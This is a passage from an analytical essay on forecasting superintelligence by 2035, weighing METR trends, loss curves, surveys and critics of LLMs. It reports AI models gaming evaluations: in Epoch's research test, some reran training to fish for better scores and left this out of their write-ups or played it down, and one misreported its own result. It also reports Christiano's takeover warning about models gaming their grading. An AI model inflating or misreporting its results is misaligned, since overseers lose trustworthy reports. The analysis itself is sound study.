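AI research became a field about 70 years ago, in 1956, and nine years remain before the end of 2035. The formula therefore gives 9/80, or about 11 per cent. Changing only the starting year to 2012, when neural networks learned to classify ImageNet's photographs, raises the answer to 9/24, or about 38 per cent. The formula also implies a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for 1956.

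In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes that crazy things rarely happen, and that imminent superintelligence would supposedly bring the largest and fastest transformation in human history. That is a fair reason for caution, but it counts more against a rapid transformation than against superintelligence arriving soon, because a laboratory could build a superintelligence in 2034 and the rest of society could still take decades to change.

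Anyone who extends a trend to predict when superintelligence will arrive has to assume that the quantity will keep growing at the same rate. They also have to assume, often without saying so, that some level of that quantity amounts to superintelligence. Anyone who relies on forecasters has to assume that people who judged other questions well will judge this one well too.

| Way of forecasting | What happens to the forecast if current methods stall |
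|---|---|
| Base rates | Nothing, because the count ignores methods |
| Trends | It fails, unless a new method continues the trend |
| Forecasters | It depends on how far they relied on LLMs |

The main trends come from LLMs, so they support the technology claim first and the timing claim mostly through it. Mira expects more from other methods, so she should be careful about citing these trends for her 0.35. Forecasters can consider every route, but many look at the same graphs, so we shouldn't count a survey and a trend line that agree as two independent pieces of evidence.

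### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known trend. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who proposed the measure, call this the 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of five hours means that the AI succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, not that the AI works for five hours.

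The January 2026 version of the method, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, uses 228 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The doubling time is shorter when the trend starts in a later year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing that update, Williams puts the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months.

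By February 2026 the horizon had reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away. Extending each of the January trends from that point gives these dates:

| Trend measured | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | early 2030 |
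| Since 2023 | 131 days | autumn 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | late 2027 |

All three dates fall well before 2035. But an AI that completes half of a set of year-long software projects is not a superintelligence, and nobody knows what horizon would be enough.

The trend seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. Such errors could easily occur with long tasks, because in the January version METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and used estimates for the rest.

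A straight line on METR's graph also doesn't have to mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

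Software tasks also tend to have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier to train models on them. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even in programming, one of METR's *Notes* from March 2026 found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

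The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is enormous. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, he estimates a test horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He derived the 26.7 hours from a general capability index rather than METR's own measurements, and some workplace tasks may be impossible for anyone. These problems could explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of more than a hundred.

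### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second trend concerns pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, in which the model learns to predict text. To measure how well it predicts, researchers test it on text it hasn't seen. For each token, or small piece of text, they take the probability p that the model gave it based on the preceding text, and calculate −ln p. The average is the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

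In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models since GPT-3.5 and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token grew by 2 per cent a year before the change and by 17 per cent a year after it.

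Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss is falling between four and ten times as fast as before, depending on how METR fits the trend, but that two broader indexes of capability show no matching break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which can raise test scores without changing loss. Whether or not they are right, the mismatch means that the sevenfold change in loss doesn't show that intelligence is growing seven times as fast.

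The steep line also doesn't have to continue. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. On this reading, the steep line shows a company catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits this explanation well. But OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, so loss can fail to reflect large improvements.

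Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The companies used different text, so their figures aren't comparable.

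None of these scales defines a point at which AI becomes superintelligent. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no measure like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Time horizons, indexes and loss are all related to capability, but a straight line on one may be a curve on another. A trend can show that progress is fast without showing how far AI is from superintelligence.

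### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Extending past trends could give a date that is much too late if AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of this. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

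The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts. A November 2026 post observed that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. In that case, each company's progress sped up once, and the gains aren't compounding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this some support. Progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

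Google DeepMind has made two statements that seem to conflict. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

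Both statements could be true. DeepMind released more models between them, so its situation may have changed. AI could also make a large contribution without raising the rate of progress. If each advance is harder than the last, a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep a steady pace. To find out whether AI is speeding up progress, we have to compare the actual rate with what it would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

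### The case for the next few years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the lecture in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

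His warning is about harm as well as timing, and it may not imply that superintelligence will arrive soon. AI systems might take over without far exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, for example by acting together in very large numbers. If a takeover does require superintelligence, anyone who accepts the warning must think superintelligence by late 2029 is at least as likely as a takeover by then.

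The best argument for so early a date is that AI's help with research might compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If research runs at double speed, a normal year's progress takes six months. If each further year's worth then takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds 12 months, however much progress we add. Real research would hit some limit long before then, but the limit might lie beyond superintelligence. METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

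The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has tried to put dates on this process. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasts extend several trends, including AI's judgement about which research to pursue, staff reports of how much AI helps them, and the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated. The resulting dates range from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to superintelligence, which would require AI to be far better than those experts.

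The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from data about the same company in the same few months. METR's report was also the biggest reason for the change in the group's forecasts. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, several of the extrapolations fail for the same reason. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa published a simpler model that put 99 per cent automation of AI research at around 2032, which is five years later but still within the timing claim's deadline.

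### Naam's case against a runaway

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. In a simplified example of a self-sustaining loop, a 10 per cent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring another 10 per cent, and so on. If the loop is only a fifth as strong, the first improvement brings another 2 per cent, then 0.4 per cent, and the total comes to 12.5 per cent. At a tenth of the strength, the total is about 11 per cent. In both cases, human effort and extra computing power still have to supply most of the progress.

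Naam gives several reasons to think the loop is weak. Real research is harder than the tests suggest. Large increases in the amount of work done by AI bring sharply diminishing returns in progress, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Ideas also get harder to find, so research may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. This last point fits DeepMind's October report well.

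He published the essay in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic and before OpenAI's loss data. Both are evidence against his claim that there were no signs of acceleration. In November he replied with the internal data from OpenAI and Google, and criticised Anthropic for making METR redact its most compelling evidence. He also admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

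The two sides disagree mainly about how much one improvement in AI speeds up the next, which better measurements inside several companies could settle. Even if Naam is right, his argument is mainly a reason to doubt superintelligence in the next year or two. He still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress", and nine years of that might be enough to reach superintelligence without an explosion. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog and takes no side on the explosion, expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. To argue against the timing claim, Naam would also need to show that ordinary fast progress won't produce superintelligence by the end of 2035.

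### What a panel of forecasters expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. It published the results of its spring survey in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May. One question asked about artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as an AI system on sale that meets two conditions:

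- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80 per cent for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming that this happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, with the experts giving a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

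It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the supposition. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.25 gives a chance of only about 20 per cent by 2039. For an even chance overall, the conditional figure has to reach 0.50/0.80, or 62.5 per cent, which happens at around 2058 if we interpolate between the experts' dates. (These are medians across many people, so the products are rough.)

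A superintelligence would easily meet the panel's standard of ability, so the panel's figures suggest that superintelligence by 2035 is unlikely. But they aren't a strict upper limit on its probability. If a laboratory built a superintelligence and kept it secret, or could run it only at enormous cost, the timing claim would be true but the panel's milestone might still be unmet. Still, someone who trusts the panel would need a good reason to give the timing claim a probability as high as Ana's 0.35. One possible reason is that the panel answered before the evidence of acceleration appeared in the autumn.

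### The forecasting record

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI. Williams recalls that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. If the forecasters' probabilities were accurate, an event they considered this unlikely should happen in about one of every 43 such forecasts.

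AI progress has surprised forecasters in other cases too, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. In the spring of 2026 the institute's panel forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that this horizon had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Cotra had forecast a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and by February she thought this was clearly too low. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had assigned a probability of less than 4 per cent to the acceleration that METR's report implied three months later.

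Other forecasts have been too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 2025, several forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates for AGI later, and in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier again, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes. Naam finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied task horizons more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google.

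Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress on tests with clear answers, such as Olympiad problems and software tasks, and overestimated its progress toward doing people's jobs in general. Superintelligence requires both kinds of ability, so the low forecasts for tests aren't enough reason to move every predicted date for superintelligence earlier.

Track records can also mislead. Most superforecasters earned the title on geopolitical questions, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to AI. By contrast, Williams notes that in 2021 *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well. That is evidence of skill, but many people write scenarios and we mostly hear about the ones that came true.

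### What failed predictions show

Sceptics sometimes argue that people have predicted intelligent machines for decades, so the latest predictions are probably wrong too. Enthusiasts may reply that we must be closer by now. Both can be partly right, as an example from *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function in a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) shows. You think there is a 0.8 chance that a letter is in your desk, and that if it is, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. As you open the drawers one at a time and find nothing, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises.

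Each drawer starts with a 0.1 probability of holding the letter, and the probability that the letter is somewhere else is 0.2. Finding four drawers empty rules out 0.4 of the total and leaves 0.6. The unopened drawers account for 0.4 of this, so the probability that the letter is in the desk is now 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The probability that it is in the next drawer is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17.

Now replace the drawers with eight periods in which superintelligence might arrive:

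| Empty periods so far | Chance that it ever arrives | Chance in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Each period that passes without superintelligence makes its arrival less likely overall, as the sceptic says (middle column), but more likely in the next period, as the enthusiast says (last column). The overall probability falls slowly at first and then steeply, because all the remaining probability of arrival is concentrated in the last few periods.

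The last column rises only because the 0.8 is spread evenly. Here is what four empty periods do to two other ways of spreading it:

| Chances for the eight periods | Chance that it ever arrives, after four empty periods | Chance in the next period, after four empty periods |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly early: 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Mostly late: 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

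Someone who expected superintelligence early has lost most of their confidence that it will ever come, and they now give the next period a chance far below the 0.40 they began with. Someone who expected it late has hardly changed their mind. In general, if a period began with a chance h of success and passed without it, the next period's chance will be higher than h only if its original probability was more than (1 − h) times that of the period that passed. The chance that superintelligence ever arrives always falls, unless it was already certain or the period that passed had no chance of success.

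If 2035 ends without superintelligence, Ana removes the 0.35 she gave to arrival by then, and her probability of arrival falls from 0.80 to 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. Whether she should then expect it in the next few years depends on how she spread the 0.45 over later dates.

The desk example leaves out two things. An empty drawer contains no clues about the other drawers, but the decades since Good's prediction produced LLMs, which Ana should weigh along with the absence of superintelligence. A failed prediction can also discredit the reasoning behind it. If someone predicted superintelligence by 2035 by extending METR's trend, and the trend continued but no superintelligence appeared, they would have to reconsider what the trend measures as well as the date.

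## How to judge whether current methods will get there

People who extend LLM trends to 2035 are usually betting that LLMs, or something descended from them, will become superintelligent. Critics reply that LLMs lack an ability that further scaling won't give them. The dispute is hard to settle because developers keep changing their methods, so a critic's correct prediction about the models of 2024 may tell us little about the models of 2030.

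### Four readings of "current methods"

People use the phrase in at least four ways, from narrow to broad:

- Scaling alone: today's models with more computing power and data, but no new ingredients.
- Extended LLMs: LLMs plus whatever developers add to them, such as training in reasoning, tools and memory.
- Deep learning: any large neural network that learns from data, whether or not it learns from text.
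- AI-assisted invention: deep learning, plus anything else that today's systems help to invent.

Each reading covers everything in the one before it. The table divides Ana's 0.35 probability for the timing claim among five ways the first superintelligence could arrive by the end of 2035 and shows, for each one, which readings would make the technology claim true.

| The first superintelligence is | Ana | Scaling alone | Extended LLMs | Deep learning | AI-assisted invention |
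|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger 2026 model | 0.02 | true | true | true | true |
| An LLM with long-term memory and new kinds of training | 0.23 | false | true | true | true |
| A neural network that learns from robots' experience, not text | 0.06 | false | false | true | true |
| A program without neural networks, designed by LLMs | 0.02 | false | false | false | true |
| A brain emulation that people develop without AI's help | 0.02 | false | false | false | false |
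| Total | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Ana's earlier figure of 0.25 was for extended LLMs. With the same beliefs but a different definition of "current methods", she could give the technology claim a probability of 0.02 or 0.33. If the robots' network arrives in 2033, both a critic who called LLMs a dead end and an enthusiast who said deep learning would be enough will have been right.

What counts as a current method also changes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes the current paradigm as pretraining a large transformer (the network design behind LLMs) on human-made data, then fine-tuning it in several stages, after which its parameters stay fixed. The report calls additions such as continual learning "evolutions" of this paradigm and reserves "paradigm shifts" for completely new designs or training procedures. But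 even the later stages of training, which looked minor in 2024, have recently begun to match or overtake pretraining in the computing power they use.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes the same drift in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*. Research teams believe they have several new things to scale up, including training models to reason, training them on images and sound, and training them to act as agents. She places all of these on "the GPT branch of the tree". Both sides of the debate over whether scaling would run out can cite these additions, either as proof that the earlier methods were not enough or as the next things to scale.

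### What 76 per cent of researchers doubted

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and about 20 per cent were students. Most respondents (76 per cent) thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

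In the question, "current AI approaches" includes much more than LLMs, but "scaling up" leaves out anything new that researchers might add. Someone who expected LLMs with a better memory to reach AGI by 2030 could therefore answer "very unlikely" without contradicting themselves. The question also set no date, so an answer to it isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Some of the coverage lost these details. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented the result as a judgment of language models, although the article correctly described the question as one about scaling. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* changed "unlikely" to the much firmer "will not be sufficient". "The wrong path" is stronger still, because a method can be insufficient by itself and still be an essential part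 of the method that succeeds.

Gizmodo also reported the 76 per cent as a share of all 475 respondents. It is probably a share of a smaller group, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on AI with physical bodies.

The result separates optimists from sceptics less neatly than the headlines suggest, because Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, also say that scaling up pretraining alone won't produce even AGI. They disagree with many sceptics about how hard it will be to add what is missing. One useful figure on that question comes from the survey, where 61.8 per cent of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit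 rules and symbols as logic does.

All of these answers predate most of the advances of 2025 and 2026. They are good evidence of what researchers thought in early 2025, but later results are better evidence of what LLMs can do now than these forecasts are.

### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects that predicting text doesn't teach a model how the physical world works. When he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company, he said it would build systems that understand the physical world, reason, plan and have persistent memory. He wants networks to predict the important features of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. This is still deep learning, so he rejects the claim that current methods will lead to superintelligence only if "current methods" is defined narrowly. In 2024 he wrote that human-level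 AI would take several years, if not a decade.

AAAI's chapter on AI with physical bodies gives a reason for this doubt. A system that only takes in text or video learns which things go together, while one that acts can learn what causes what by trying things. But the chapter acknowledges that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes. LLMs already act in software and simulations during their later training, so the objection is stronger against scaling alone than against extended LLMs. It remains a serious worry for robotics, laboratory work and other areas that lack good simulations.

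Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs imitate what people say and have no goals of their own in the world. In his view, they therefore have nothing to check their actions against, and they don't keep learning as they work. He still expects people to build superintelligence eventually. It is easy to mistake him for a supporter of LLMs because advocates of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually outperform the alternatives.

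Reinforcement learning now gives LLMs a goal, which weakens the first half of his objection. The second half has held up better. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test, based on a complex board game, of whether AI gets better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly, and reported that AI struggled. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, lists persistent memory, causal reasoning and continual learning as the abilities people most often say scaling alone doesn't address. Developers can give a model notes or a searchable record of past work, but consulting these is different from having become better at the task.

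François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, thinks that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that LLMs mostly reapply patterns from their training. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his 2024 claim that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by "five to 10 years". But by 2025 he had shortened his own forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five, partly because newer models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems. The quotation alone is therefore very misleading about his present view.

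The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks need symbolic models of the world that explicitly represent things and their relations. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also suspects that recent models do best where a computer can check the answer and will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He has long considered AGI achievable with a better mixture of methods, but he gives no date in the essay. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would accomplish ten difficult tasks. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no AI had accomplished any of them.

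Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, raises a less familiar objection. Models that learn from human writing inherit human concepts, and he doubts that computation alone can discover fundamentally new ones. To illustrate this, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science that existed before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that such a model could work out general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

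That seems right about a model that only reads, but Newton's contemporaries would also have failed if they couldn't build instruments and run experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof. So AI can discover things that no human knew, although mathematicians can state this result with concepts they already had. Even if the limit is real, it might only apply to a single system, and Chalmers's argument about large numbers of fast thinkers would still hold.

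### What the ARC results test

Chollet's objection is the easiest to test because he designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test it. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver has to find a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive worlds without instructions, so the solver must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all the tasks in both benchmarks.

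| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Leading models | – | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) report the early scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores, and Mowshowitz quotes the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. So whatever stopped o3 from solving such problems in 2025 was not a permanent limit on systems of this general kind.

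It is harder to say whether these are still the systems Chollet had in mind. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long histories instead of discarding them. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the near-perfect September score to this surrounding software, which developers call a harness.

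The improvement came from both the model and the harness, the software around it. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that similar harness changes raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public version of ARC-AGI-3. If the harness accounted for the whole improvement, Sol should have done about as well as Astra, but it scored some 60 points lower. The comparison is rough because the two models faced different sets of problems, but that difference alone can't explain so large a gap. Scores also rose from under 1 per cent to 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

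The adapted scores depended on a better memory that someone had to add to the LLM. They are excellent evidence that current methods work if "current methods" includes such additions, but no evidence if it means scaling alone. A critic who said in 2024 that LLMs couldn't do this should therefore say whether an LLM with a harness counts as an LLM, and an enthusiast who cites the 100 per cent score should apply the same rule when an LLM with a harness fails.

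Marcus drew a different conclusion from the same results. ARC Prize found that Astra described unfamiliar worlds in compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and uses symbolic models of the world. Whether it vindicates him depends on where the symbols came from. If OpenAI's engineers built in a separate symbolic component, they changed the method in the way he recommended. If an ordinary neural network learned to write down rules because that helped it solve problems, then he was right that the ability matters but wrong if he thought LLMs couldn't acquire it.

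ARC Prize's examples look like text the model wrote for itself, which favours the second explanation. They aren't conclusive, and Marcus himself complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. The IEEE overview includes the general point that passing a test can't show how a system passed it.

Smaller systems can also do well on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in the year's open competition scored 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous winner. The winning programs are open source, run without an internet connection and rely partly on symbolic reasoning and on adapting to each problem during the test. Very different methods can evidently solve the same puzzles, so success on them is a poor guide to which method will reach superintelligence.

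A perfect score also shows only that a system matches humans at something nearly everyone can do. How much it should raise someone's probability for the technology claim depends on why they doubted LLMs. It removes most of the doubt about whether LLMs can handle unfamiliar problems, but much less of the doubt about whether they can learn from experience over months, because a game that ends after a few hundred moves hardly tests that.

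### Can AI invent the next method?

A test of research ability gave a much less favourable result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new technique for the later stages of training. Researchers had recently published such a technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it or could use the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of time on specialised chips, worth thousands of dollars, and had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and analyse the results.

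OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the slowdown, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 developed a technique that did not improve performance, contrary to the model's own report.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

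Newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they appeared to have memorised details of the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the same and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

The test sets a high standard, because Epoch compared the models with a human idea that had already succeeded. Most research ideas fail, and a good human researcher with the same 3,000 hours might well have found nothing either. The test also covers just one invention. But Epoch's result fits another that MINT Research describes, from a Princeton evaluation project called CRUX. AI agents wrote papers on questions that human researchers had been working on themselves, and those researchers graded the papers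 and rejected them.

Some evidence points the other way. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that the abilities AI research requires are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to The Decoder, Sol carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model from a fairly vague instruction, and Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. This evidence is compatible with Epoch's result, because a system can be very useful for improving a known method long before it can find a new one.

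The distinction matters most to people who use the broadest reading. If LLMs can do only incremental work, they may perfect extended LLMs but contribute little to whatever replaces them. People who expect LLMs to fall short of superintelligence and then invent their successor therefore need evidence of the ability that Epoch's test found lacking, while people who expect extended LLMs to succeed through many small improvements don't.

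The fished-for scores also illustrate a deeper difficulty, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. AI improves when training rewards better work, so developers need a way to recognise better work quickly. In mathematics a proof checker can do this. Nobody has a comparable test of general intelligence beyond the human level, and a system under strong pressure to score well may learn to exploit flaws in whatever test is used. This problem seems a stronger reason to doubt the technology claim than most lists of missing abilities, because it would remain even if developers supplied every ability listed. It may be less of an obstacle if AI can help to build and check the tests, but developers would then have to trust systems that have been caught inflating their own results.

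### Methods nobody has thought of yet

To judge whether current methods will reach superintelligence first, we also have to consider rival methods, including some that nobody has thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford describes a version of this problem in science, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, and that their successors then accepted a theory nobody had considered, which fitted the old evidence just as well. Darwin, for example, supposed that particles from all over the body collect in the reproductive organs and carry a parent's traits to its offspring. He never considered that parent and offspring might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material.

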